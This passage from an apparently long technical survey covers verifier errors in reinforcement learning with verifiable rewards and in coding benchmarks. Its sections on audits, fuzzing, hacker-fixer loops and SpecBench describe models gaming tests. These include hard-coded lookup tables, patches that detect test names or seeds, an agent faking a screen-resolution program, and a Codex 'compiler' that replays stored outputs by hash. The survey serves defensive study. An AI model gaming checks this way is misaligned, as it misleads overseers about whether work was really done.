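*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

and the number of attempts does not appear in it. If the model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, the ceiling is 69%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a more general formula that also covers a limited number of attempts. In this example, three attempts yield a correct submission with probability 26%, against 27% with a perfect judge. Fifty attempts yield 69%, against more than 99%. An imperfect judge thus does little damage when the model makes only a few attempts.

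The ceiling rises only if the model improves or the judge becomes stricter. Suppose *p* is 10% and every wrong program errs on 5% of inputs. With three hidden tests, *f* is about 86% and the ceiling is 11%. With 100 tests, *f* is 0.6% and the ceiling is 95%.

Rerunning a deterministic test suite gives the same result. If the judge is a language model, taking a majority vote over repeated judgments helps only if the errors are sufficiently independent. Iyengar shows that the ceiling falls if voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. This happened on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on the science questions of GPQA.

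#### Measurements on short Python problems

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for real models. They judged programs by the original tests of MBPP and of HumanEval, another collection of short Python problems. They decided which accepted programs were correct by running the much larger test suites of the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

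Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship was close to linear across the Command, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models. Several weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched it even with unlimited resampling. Problems that had poor tests caused most of the effect. The extended test suites may also miss errors, so the true ceilings may be lower still.

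Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They scored an accepted correct program as +1, an accepted wrong one as 0, −1, −2, −4 or −8, and no submission as 0. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even though the score did not penalise extra attempts, and for some weak models it was zero.

If a correct program scores 1 and a wrong one scores −*c*, submitting an accepted program raises the expected score only if the share of accepted programs that are correct exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% for *c* = 4. On a single problem this share stays the same from attempt to attempt, so the model should either keep trying or never start. But across a collection, the problems still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, where *p* is small and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. At some point, further attempts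 on the remaining problems lower the expected score.

Iyengar describes a replication on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the competition problems of CodeContests, but reports that false-positive rates rise with a model's ability, which appears to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. The two trends can both hold because the works use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues divide the wrong accepted programs by all accepted programs, while Iyengar divides them by all wrong programs, which gives *f*. A weak model with *p* = 20% and *f* = 10% has a false positive in 29% of its accepted programs. A strong model with *p* = 80% and *f* = 30% has one in only 7%. Each of its wrong programs is three times as likely to pass, perhaps because its mistakes are subtler, but it writes only a quarter as many wrong programs.

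### When training changes the outputs

Resampling doesn't change the model, but in RLVR the judge's scores do, so *p* and *f* change during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this with a simplified model of training in which the average reward never falls.

Let *a* be the share of outputs that the judge accepts, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The average reward is *a*, and the share of correct outputs is *a*(1 − *q*). If training raises *a* from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 10% to 30%, the reward improves by ten percentage points and correctness falls from 45% to 42%. In general, correctness falls whenever

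*a* · (rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*) · (rate of change of *a*).

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted outputs shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because the judge accepts more outputs.

Two mechanisms can raise *q*. First, wrong accepted outputs contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a growing share strengthens its own growth, other things being equal. Second, updates that favour correct outputs over rejected ones may favour wrong accepted outputs even more. The second effect can also work in the opposite direction, and if it is strong enough in that direction, *q* falls.

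Moya and colleagues also prove that the judge's own records cannot show whether it has accepted wrong outputs. Imagine two situations with the same judge and model, one in which every accepted output is correct and one in which some are wrong. The judge returns the same scores in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. A monitor that relies only on those records will raise an alarm equally often in both, and more data from the same judge will not help.

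This worst-case result allows for every possible labelling of the accepted outputs as correct or incorrect, even one that counts a lookup table as a correct prime checker. Someone who reads the code and knows what a prime is can rule out such labellings. In practice, detecting false positives requires information about the target from outside the judge. Moya and colleagues get it by checking some accepted outputs for correctness. Hidden tests can also supply such information, as long as their results don't become part of the training signal.

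### How reuse makes hidden tests visible

A model can quickly learn the answers to hidden tests if the judge returns the number of correct answers. With 100 yes/no answers, a model that knows the questions can change one answer at a time and learn all the correct answers after at most 101 submissions.

Reuse can mislead people who have no such plan. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an ordinary analysis of pure noise. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the same held-out set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were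 random. Using the held-out set twice, once to choose attributes and once to score the classifier, was enough to inflate the result.

#### Counting bits of feedback

Dwork and colleagues show that the damage depends on how many bits the judge reveals. If all its feedback so far fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* different histories. For a fixed training procedure, with its random choices also fixed in advance, each history leads to one next program. The union bound over these 2^*k* programs gives

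*m* ≥ (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is essentially the Occam bound with bits of feedback in place of bits of program. At ε = 5%, each bit of feedback requires about 14 more hidden tests, so a thousand pass/fail verdicts could require about 14,000 in the worst case.

Often far fewer tests are needed, because predictable verdicts carry little information. If a model submits programs until one passes, every verdict before the last is "fail", so a million submissions can produce only a million different histories, and 370 tests are enough. An algorithm called SparseValidate extends this to cases where at most *B* of *N* verdicts are of the rarer kind, which allows at most about *N*^*B* histories. For 1,000 verdicts with at most ten of the rarer kind, the number of tests needed falls from 14,000 to about 1,500.

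Detailed feedback reveals much more about the hidden tests. With 100 tests, a pass/fail verdict reveals at most one bit, the number of tests passed reveals fewer than seven bits, and a separate result for each test can reveal up to 100. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, describes a case of per-test feedback in SWE-rebench V2, a set of software tasks, where every failed submission returned the name and status of every hidden test. The developers then limited the feedback to correctness, scores and counts. This closes the largest leak, but repeated scores and counts still reveal some information.

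These figures apply to an optimiser that extracts everything it can from each bit. Ordinary training is far less efficient, so a real test suite may last much longer than the bound suggests, but we can't work out from the bound how much longer.

#### A reusable held-out set

*Thresholdout*, the main algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, answers questions about average scores while revealing as little as possible about the held-out set. For each program it does the following:

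1. It compares the average score on the visible examples with the average score on the held-out ones.
2. If the difference is below a threshold with some random noise added, it returns the visible score. The optimiser then learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and reduces a budget *B* by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

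In the terms used here, the algorithm spends its budget only when the visible-hidden gap is large. To answer *N* questions to within τ, with probability 1 − δ, the number of held-out examples it needs is of the order of

(ln(*N*/δ)/τ²) · min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*N*/δ)/τ))}.

The first factor is what *N* questions would need if the optimiser had fixed them all in advance, and the second is how many times more is needed because it can adapt. *N* can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of large gaps grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout reported accuracy correctly to within its tolerance. When 20 of the attributes carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover those settings.

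The number of examples needed grows as 1/τ², so estimating a pass rate to within one percentage point takes 25 times as many examples as estimating it to within five. Thresholdout can show that a program which passes every visible test does much worse on other inputs, but with a tolerance of 4% it can return a perfect visible score for a program that fails on 3% of inputs.

#### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on an ordinary leaderboard. The attacker submits *N* random lists of yes/no answers, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote on each question. Each kept list agrees with the *m* hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds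 chance by on the order of √(*N*/*m*), although the attacker knows nothing about the task.

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 an entrant's published score can improve only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions they make. The published scores therefore change few enough times for the counting argument above to apply.

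| Leaderboard | Error in the best published score after *N* submissions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary leaderboard under the attack | At least of order √(*N*/*m*) |
| Ladder, against any strategy | At most of order (ln(*Nm*)/*m*)^(1/3) |
| Any leaderboard, in the worst case | At least of order √(ln *N*/*m*) |

Doubling the number of submissions multiplies the first error by about 1.4 and barely changes the second. The Ladder can do this because it guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far. Blum and Hardt cite results showing that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *m*² adaptively chosen submissions. The Ladder's guarantee assumes one account per entrant. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if someone holds *M* accounts, keeping the error within τ takes about *M*/τ³ examples, up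 to logarithmic factors. Training runs that share their results would have the same effect as multiple accounts.

Reusing hidden tests can be harmless in practice. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. There had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. In reinforcement learning, however, every reward can influence the next update. Hidden tests used only to choose between a few finished models should therefore stay informative for much longer than tests that supply the reward.

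### Judges that are learned from examples

So far the judge has been a fixed list of tests. A judge can also be a model trained on labelled examples of good and bad work, and may then overfit to those examples. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study judges that look for the first faulty step in a step-by-step solution. They assume that a known class *H* contains a perfect judge, and ask how many examples it takes to find a good one.

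The easier goal is a judge that errs on at most a share ε of solutions drawn from the same distribution as its training examples. If *H* is finite, (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled solutions are enough, or about 370 for a million possible judges. The proof uses the same union bound as before, applied to candidate judges instead of candidate programs.

That guarantee fails when a model revises its solutions in response to the judge. If the judge rejects step four, the model can rewrite that step and try again until a solution passes. The judge's feedback shifts the solutions away from the original distribution, so a low average error on ordinary solutions does not guarantee a low error on solutions adapted to pass.

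Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal called *trustable* verification. On most problems, the judge must reject every faulty solution, however the model produced it, so resampling cannot find a false positive on those problems. How hard it is to learn such a judge depends on how many correct solutions a problem has.

If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, about 370 problems are again enough for a million candidate judges. If the set of possible steps is finite, the learner can build its own negative examples by replacing one step in each correct solution with every other possible step. A judge trained this way would reject a valid solution that is missing from the reference set of correct solutions.

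If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one random correct solution per training problem, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to |*H*| instead of its logarithm. The proof constructs a class in which each judge rejects a different group of solutions and accepts all the others, and only one group is faulty. A correct example shows only that its own group is sound, so the learner must see examples from a large share of the groups. A learner with a million judges to choose from needs more than 250,000 examples before it can safely accept even half of the correct solutions.

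This worst case has no structure that the learner could use. Suppose instead that there are *n* possible rules of inference and each judge allows a different subset of them. There are 2^*n* such judges, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to *n*. The learner accepts a solution only if every judge consistent with its examples accepts it, which here means allowing only the rules that appear in its examples of correct solutions. As long as the class of judges contains a perfect one, this method never accepts a faulty solution, even in the worst case above, and its only errors are rejections of correct solutions.

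Few real judges have such an assurance, since nobody knows whether a neural network's class contains a perfect judge. Even the trustable guarantee with few correct solutions does not cover a fraction ε of problems. On those, the judge may accept any number of faulty solutions, and a model in training is rewarded for each one it finds.

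## Audits: how often real test suites accept wrong programs

Since some wrong program always passes an incomplete test suite in an ordinary programming language, audits look for the ones that capable models or people actually write. They usually take four steps:

1. Write wrong programs on purpose, or collect programs that already exist.
2. Run the deployed test suite and keep the programs that pass.
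3. Confirm that each of these is wrong by running it on an input where its output is incorrect.
4. Add a test for that input, and check that the correct program still passes and the wrong one now fails.

In the prime example, an auditor could add 13 to the suite to reject the lookup table, but a table with a sixth entry for 13 would pass.

An audit measures exposure, meaning that a hole exists and a particular attacker found it. A model in training may never find that hole, or it may find others that the attacker missed. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that these rates understate what happens in training, but they found no direct measurement. They also show why the third step matters. The original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that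 a larger suite rejected, but only about half of those programs were actually wrong.

### An audit of software repair tasks

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) applied all four steps to software repair. A model receives a code repository and an issue describing a bug or missing feature, then writes a patch that changes the code. The judge runs tests from the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch.

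The main sample is 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset and dropped one whose gold patch failed, so the sample covers only two of the benchmark's twelve repositories. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the issue, the tests that a fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, labelled as the fix it must not write. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

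Some of these patches could be correct, so Rajan compared each with the gold patch. A comparison of the changed lines caught exact copies. For the rest, another model wrote a script for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both patches. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the gold patch. Each of the other 11 tasks had at least one passing patch that behaved differently from the gold patch, which gives a rate of 22.4%.

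Several of these patches are plain memorisation. One Django task required converting binary data, and the accepted patch returned the literal text "memoryview" for every such input. Another patch set its security variables only for the file name used in the test. A third checked which function had called it and changed its behaviour only inside two named tests. Other cases are less clear, because a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be a valid fix. Counting only the patches that looked like hacks when read gives 8 tasks (16.3%), and counting only those that differ from the gold patch on inputs the issue mentions gives 4 (8.2%).

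These figures replace older ones that other authors still cite. Gupta and Joshi give the older figures, 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and at least 25.0% for R2E-Gym, a training set of repair tasks. The older SWE-bench figure included the three tasks that accepted only the gold fix. The current R2E-Gym figure is a range, 2 to 4 of 16 tasks, because Rajan had saved only excerpts of the patches and could not test the doubtful ones.

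The rate also depends on the attacker. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on more than twice as many tasks. When Rajan withheld the gold excerpt, Sonnet's rate fell to 32.0%, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the gold fix. An auditor who didn't compare patches with the gold fix would have counted these correct patches as exploits.

| Task collection | Attacker | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
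|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 4, with gold excerpt | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 5.5, with gold excerpt | 28 or 29 of 49 in each of three runs (57.8%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Sonnet 5.5, without gold excerpt | 14 to 18 of 49 in each of three runs (32.0%) |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Sonnet 5.5 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | 2 of 62 |

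For the last three collections, all released in 2026, the attacker had one attempt per task with the tests hidden and one with them visible. Rajan counted an exploit only if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed. On SWE-bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks had a passing patch that the checks could not classify, so 23% is a lower bound. One confirmed exploit there, for a task that required code to rewrite search queries, consisted of a 16-entry table of the queries in the tests.

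#### Patches from models that nobody told to cheat

An attacker told to cheat shows what cheating a test suite fails to catch. To see what ordinary attempts contain, Rajan examined the fine-tuning data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. The data consisted of 5,016 recorded attempts at tasks from a collection called SWE-smith, each kept because its patch passed the tests.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the gold fix and found that 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on inputs that the issue describes. A model then reviewed the differences and judged 60 patches (6.9%) to be wrong. Most of the others differed harmlessly, for instance in the order or formatting of the output. One wrong patch checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a hard-coded table. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components, which looks more like unfinished work.

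A wider search of the same data raised the number of confirmed wrong patches to 324. For 290 of them, Rajan has a test that the gold fix passes and the wrong patch fails; for the other 34, no test met both conditions. In Open-SWE-Traces, a newer NVIDIA dataset, 9 of 384 patches (2.3%) were wrong, and all nine have such a test.

Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE 1.1 (0.9%). The search left out tasks whose tests Rajan had already fixed, so the 12 patches came from eight tasks on which the earlier attack had found nothing. The 0.9% depends on a strict rule, which counted a patch as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts using different rules and models.

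Leaderboards give only limited evidence that models profit from weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But most of this gap arises because the exploitable tasks are easier to pass by any means. Sonnet 5.5 could pass only 32 of the 49 tasks at all, and 28 of those were exploitable. With three attacker runs combined, a modest effect remained after Rajan accounted for this (*p* = 0.014).

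The audit's main weakness is its reliance on models. Models from a single company wrote the attacks, the comparison scripts and the reviews, and no person labelled the patches in the training data or on the leaderboards. In two reviews of the SWE-smith patches by different models, the share of wrong fixes ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Test suites also reject correct programs, and in repair tasks this may be the more common error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for both errors in SWE-Gym, another training set. They audited 2,265 tasks and judged individual checks in 2,001 of them.

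Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, examined every check in the tests that a fix must make pass. If a check seemed to require something that neither the issue nor the repository specified, an agent wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in that detail. The tests rejected a reasonable witness on 1,091 tasks (55%), which were counted as flawed.

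In one task, the issue asks for a warning about an outdated feature without giving its wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. A model can pass only by guessing that sentence or by having seen it, so the test favours memorised answers over correct work. Flawed tests also make tasks look harder than they are. In one training sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

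The 55% may be somewhat too high. Two authors checked 45 of the flagged details without knowing the verdicts, and agreed that the issue and the repository had left the detail open in only 33 cases. Further checks found proportionally fewer errors among the cleared tasks, in 2 of 79.

To measure wrong acceptances, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that the small model had written and that passed the tests, all on tasks that had survived the first check. They found 26.1% to be wrong and could not classify another 37.3%. A patch counted as wrong only if it changed behaviour that was the same in the original code and the gold patch. This rule misses incomplete fixes, but it catches damage to behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. Rajan's review of the SWE-smith data did not consider such damage, which may partly explain why 26.1% is so much higher than Rajan's 6.9%. The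 kind of model that wrote the patches probably matters too.

#### The clean-up of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro had already been cleaned up when Rajan attacked it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. The project repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

Most of this work dealt with correct solutions that failed. In 141 tasks, the main defect was that the tests enforced a requirement the instruction never stated, and in another 15 the instruction contradicted the tests. Many more tasks had faults in the grading scripts or the software environment. The engineers usually added the missing requirement to the instruction. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the new text, and the repair was kept only if that solution passed. Before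 the clean-up, every system tested failed on 18 of the tasks with repaired instructions. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18.

Insufficient tests were the main defect in only 34 tasks. In one of them, from a project called flipt, the tests checked only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored or returned anything passed. The engineers discarded 33 of the tasks rather than write new tests for them, and kept the other after adding a single check.

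Rajan found 23 exploitable tasks in a sample of 100 from the benchmark after this clean-up. The two results are compatible, because the clean-up's last round of audits was poorly suited to finding wrong patches that pass the tests. One audit compared the instruction, the tests and the reference patch without running any code. The other ran strong models on every task but examined only their failures.

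### How added tests reject correct programs

Adding tests can strengthen a weak suite, but each new test may also reject correct programs. Suppose an auditor adds a test that requires the prime checker to raise an error on 0, because the reference program does so. The task covers only positive numbers, so the new test wrongly rejects a correct program that returns "not prime" for 0.

Tests written by language models are often wrong. When Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits on SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. One test required a Django function to decode special characters, although the function is meant to encode them.

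Asking a model whether a test works is no substitute for running it. In Rajan's experiments, a model judged whether each new test would block its exploit. Running the tests gave a conclusive answer for 61 of those the judge approved, and the judge was wrong about 30. Of these 30 tests, 14 rejected the gold patch and the other 16 accepted both the gold patch and the exploit. In the run without a check against the gold patch, the judge considered 7 of 8 exploitable tasks repaired, and running the tests confirmed one of those repairs.

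Running each new test on the gold patch removes the worst mistakes, but the gold patch is only one of many correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues also required each test to accept every passing patch that they had not identified as wrong. This stricter rule protects correct solutions, but the 493 new tests it left, on 143 tasks, caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample.

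### Attacking the judge before training

The same methods can test a judge before any model trains against it. One of them, which software engineers call *fuzzing*, is to feed a program many odd or faulty inputs and see what it does. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed three kinds of judge used in RLVR. For each kind, Ray wrote one version with deliberate bugs and one strict version, generated faulty answers, and compared the two versions' verdicts.

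The buggy judges accepted 83.2% of wrong answers in mathematics, 86.9% of wrong tool calls (structured commands to other software) and 55.7% of wrong programs. The strict judges accepted none. Ray chose both the bugs and the wrong answers, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common such bugs are in practice. The experiment gives better evidence of which repairs help. In a separate test on 100 wrong programs, the buggy code judge accepted 55. It accepted 26 after Ray stopped it from treating printed text as a correct answer, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

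Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Ray warns that strict checkers can reject correct answers, but here both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers. A third tool rejected all 80 faulty tool calls only because it could not parse any of them, so its perfect score is no evidence that it can recognise a wrong call.

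#### CodeHacker

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, attack programs from programming contests with a system that reads each program and searches for an input that breaks it. The targets pass a benchmark's tests but are known to be wrong because they fail the contest's official ones. An attack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, a trusted solution handles it correctly, and the target fails on it.

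The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.83% of the targets, and 23.76% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Finding a counterexample can take insight into a program, which is one reason random tests miss so many errors.

With the new inputs added, the share of wrong programs that the benchmark's tests reject rose from 85.72% to 96.31% on problems with a single correct output, and from 84.04% to 96.05% on problems that allow several. The share of correct programs accepted fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. This loss is much smaller than when tests are added in software repair, probably because a contest problem states exactly which inputs are legal and which outputs are right. About 4% of the wrong programs still passed, and the best attacker had failed on more than a third of targets that were certainly wrong.

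#### Hacker-fixer loops

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated both attacking and repairing agent benchmarks. They first had three frontier models attack 1,968 computer-terminal tasks for agents. The models found exploits on 323 tasks (16%) even though they could not read the judge's code. For a task that required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, an agent replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Many of the exploits involved tampering with the environment, so the 16% is not a rate of memorisation.

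The repair loop uses three models. A *hacker* tries to pass without solving the task, a *fixer* changes the judge to block the exploit, and a *solver* attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes, and then the hacker attacks again. The hacker may read the judge's code, and fixers working on similar tasks share their repairs.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, and measured the results with a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, and KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors.

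| Share that passes the judge | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 76% → 0% | 39.2% → 16.7% |
| Attacks based on known exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Honest attempts | 98% → 98% | 76.1% → 65.2% |

On Terminal-Bench, the repairs made honest attempts fail more often. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, a new test compared intermediate values with those of the reference solution, so it rejected legitimate fixes that used a slightly different method.

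The KernelBench column has a similar problem that its figures don't show. In that test, one fixed reference solution replaced the solver. It never used the standard function for loading custom code, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking that function, and the final judge rejected every honest attempt. The 98% comes from an extra repair that loosened the judge after the loop had finished. Loosening an earlier version of the judge in the same way raised the success rate of attacks without hints from 0% to 61%.

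The zeros for KernelBench do not show that the judge is sound. Zhong and colleagues collected the attack programs once and ran the same programs against each version of the judge, so none of the attacks were adapted to the repairs. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

Even a loop that stops by itself shows only that one hacker failed within its budget. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), a follow-up that also isolates the judge from the agent, lets the loop stop as soon as the hacker uses up its attempts. Rajan reports that this method cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%, so about one attack in eight still succeeded.

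Testing judges with deliberately damaged outputs can reveal flaws that an agent trying to cheat doesn't find. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task to cheat on scientific tasks, and it failed on all 61 that it finished. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, damaged them in simple ways, and submitted them. Five judges accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only a table's row count and smallest value, so it gave full marks even after Rajan had replaced the required locations with "not a number".

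Some wrong programs would pass no matter what tests were added. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same traces, so the judge cannot tell the two apart.

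## Measurements: coding agents scored on visible and hidden tests

Audits find wrong programs that a test suite would accept. To learn how often agents write such programs when nobody tells them to cheat, researchers let an agent work against visible tests and then score its finished program on hidden ones. The gap between the two scores depends both on how often agents game the tests and on how much harder the hidden tests are.

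### SpecBench: single features and their combinations

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench from 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser, whose reference program has about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel, whose reference program has about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, a skeleton of the program and visible tests that each check a single feature. The hidden tests combine features that the specification requires. In the SQL database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The tasks have 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 hidden ones in total. Each reference program passes all the tests for its task, so every task can be completed.

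The experiments used three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. An outer search loop asked the agent again and again to improve its program, using one of three strategies:

- AIDE grows a tree of programs. At each step it picks the most promising one and has the agent draft, debug or improve a version of it.
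- Linear improves one program step by step and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but keeps the version with the best visible score.

In about 2,000 runs, visible scores were close to 100% for most combinations of agent and strategy, while hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code with every strategy. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest with AIDE, so no strategy was clearly safer. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew as the search went on.

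Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The visible tests may explain part of the trend, because their number hardly changes with task size. Short tasks have 53 on average and long tasks have 54, although the reference programs for long tasks are nine times as long. That is about ten visible tests per thousand lines for short tasks and just over one for long tasks, so the visible tests leave much more of a large program's behaviour unchecked.

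Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite, in one condition making them about as hard as the hidden tests, and left the hidden suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They argue that the added tests help an agent that could handle the combinations but had no signal to do so, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for the agent.

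The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 hidden tests. Each is worth nine points, so the improvement corresponds to about three tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores can also shrink even if the program is no better, because harder visible tests lower the visible score.

### A compiler that stored its answers

The clearest case of memorisation in SpecBench comes from the C compiler task. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. The visible tests for this task are 46 small C programs with known outputs. In one run, Codex produced a "compiler" that worked as follows:

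1. During development, the agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the machine, and recorded their outputs.
2. It stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, indexed by a hash of each program's source text. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different hash.
3. When the judge supplied a program to compile, the submission computed its hash and looked it up in the table.
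4. It then produced assembly code that did nothing except write the stored output.

This submission passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the 299 hidden ones. It contained no parser and no code generator, so adding even one space to a visible test program would probably have made it fail that test.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE ranked programs by visible score, so it selected the lookup table, which scored 44 points higher on the visible tests and 43 points lower on the hidden ones. This kind of reversal makes two rewards hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues. The table was also less than half as long as the compiler, so AIDE would have selected it even if it had simply preferred shorter programs.

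A program for the SQL database task also had a large gap, 65 points, though it had memorised nothing. It passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering, without a shared record of which columns existed at each stage. When a query joined employees with departments and then grouped the result by a department column, the grouping code could not find the column that the join had added. A programmer could repair this unfinished database, but someone writing a real compiler could use almost nothing from the stored-answer one.

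### Does the gap measure hacking or lack of skill?

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, a definition that other authors dispute. A lack of skill explains most of their results at least as well as reward hacking does. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had nearly the same visible scores as stronger models but much lower hidden scores. Weaker models mainly produced more programs like the SQL database, with features that worked only in isolation. Deliberate exploits were rare, which counts against the other possible explanation, that weak models cheat more because they can't do the task.

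Ordinary mistakes can produce a gap about as large as Claude Code's, even when nobody has gamed the tests. Suppose a program handles every feature correctly on its own, and any two features work together with probability 90%, independently of the other pairs. A hidden test that combines four features depends on six pairs, so it passes with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If the visible tests check each feature separately, the visible score is 100% and the gap is 47 points.

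Giving some agents the specification without the visible tests would better separate the two explanations. If their hidden scores matched those of the other agents, the visible tests would not have drawn the other agents away from the target. SpecBench does not make this comparison, but an appendix comes close.

#### Claude's C Compiler

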